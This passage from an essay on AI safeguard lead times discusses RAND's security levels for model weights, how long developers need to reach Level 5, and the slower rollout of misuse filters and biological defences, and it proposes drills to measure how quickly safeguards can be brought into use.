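The best public evidence on installation times concerns protecting model weights from theft. In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND defined five security levels, ranging up to Level 5, which is meant to stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable state hackers. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. RAND warned that if AI advanced rapidly over the next few years, adequate security would require investment to begin immediately.

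Level 5 takes years to reach. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the parts that developers must plan years in advance, such as constructing facilities, buying hardware and building up the organisation. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes a national effort over two to three years aimed at "optionality", meaning that developers could adopt Level 5 when they need it. This is the same idea as the 5-unit preparation in the example, on a far larger scale.

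A developer that waits for a dangerous capability before starting on Level 5 will be too late, unless it is willing to hold the model back for years. Even starting today may be too late, because at the running example's 25% yearly chance, the capability has a 58% chance of arriving before a three-year project is finished. The decision to start on this safeguard therefore has to be based on a forecast or a scenario rather than on the capability threshold.

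It is less clear how far developers still have to go. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the leading companies at roughly Level 3. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker notes that companies don't state their levels publicly and guesses that most are between Levels 2 and 3. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* estimates that the companies are at least several years from even a reduced version of Level 5. It also quotes RAND's finding that experts disagree about what the higher levels require. Some thought Level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

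Lead times for safeguards against misuse are harder to establish. A company can add a filter to a chat service without any construction, but covering every use of its models may take much longer. Anthropic left its contractors' chats without bioweapon filters for almost a year, but that gap in coverage doesn't show how long installation has to take. Defences outside the companies may be slower still. *Closing the AI Security Gap* considered a sharp jump in biological capabilities plausible within six to twelve months, and warned that outbreak detection and countermeasure production take longer to scale up.

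Developers could fill some of these gaps with drills in which they pretend that a test has just found the capability, then record how long staff take to confirm the result and get every safeguard working. In the running example, waiting for the threshold would be reasonable if that took two weeks, but if it took a year, the company would need to start work on the safeguards before the capability appeared.
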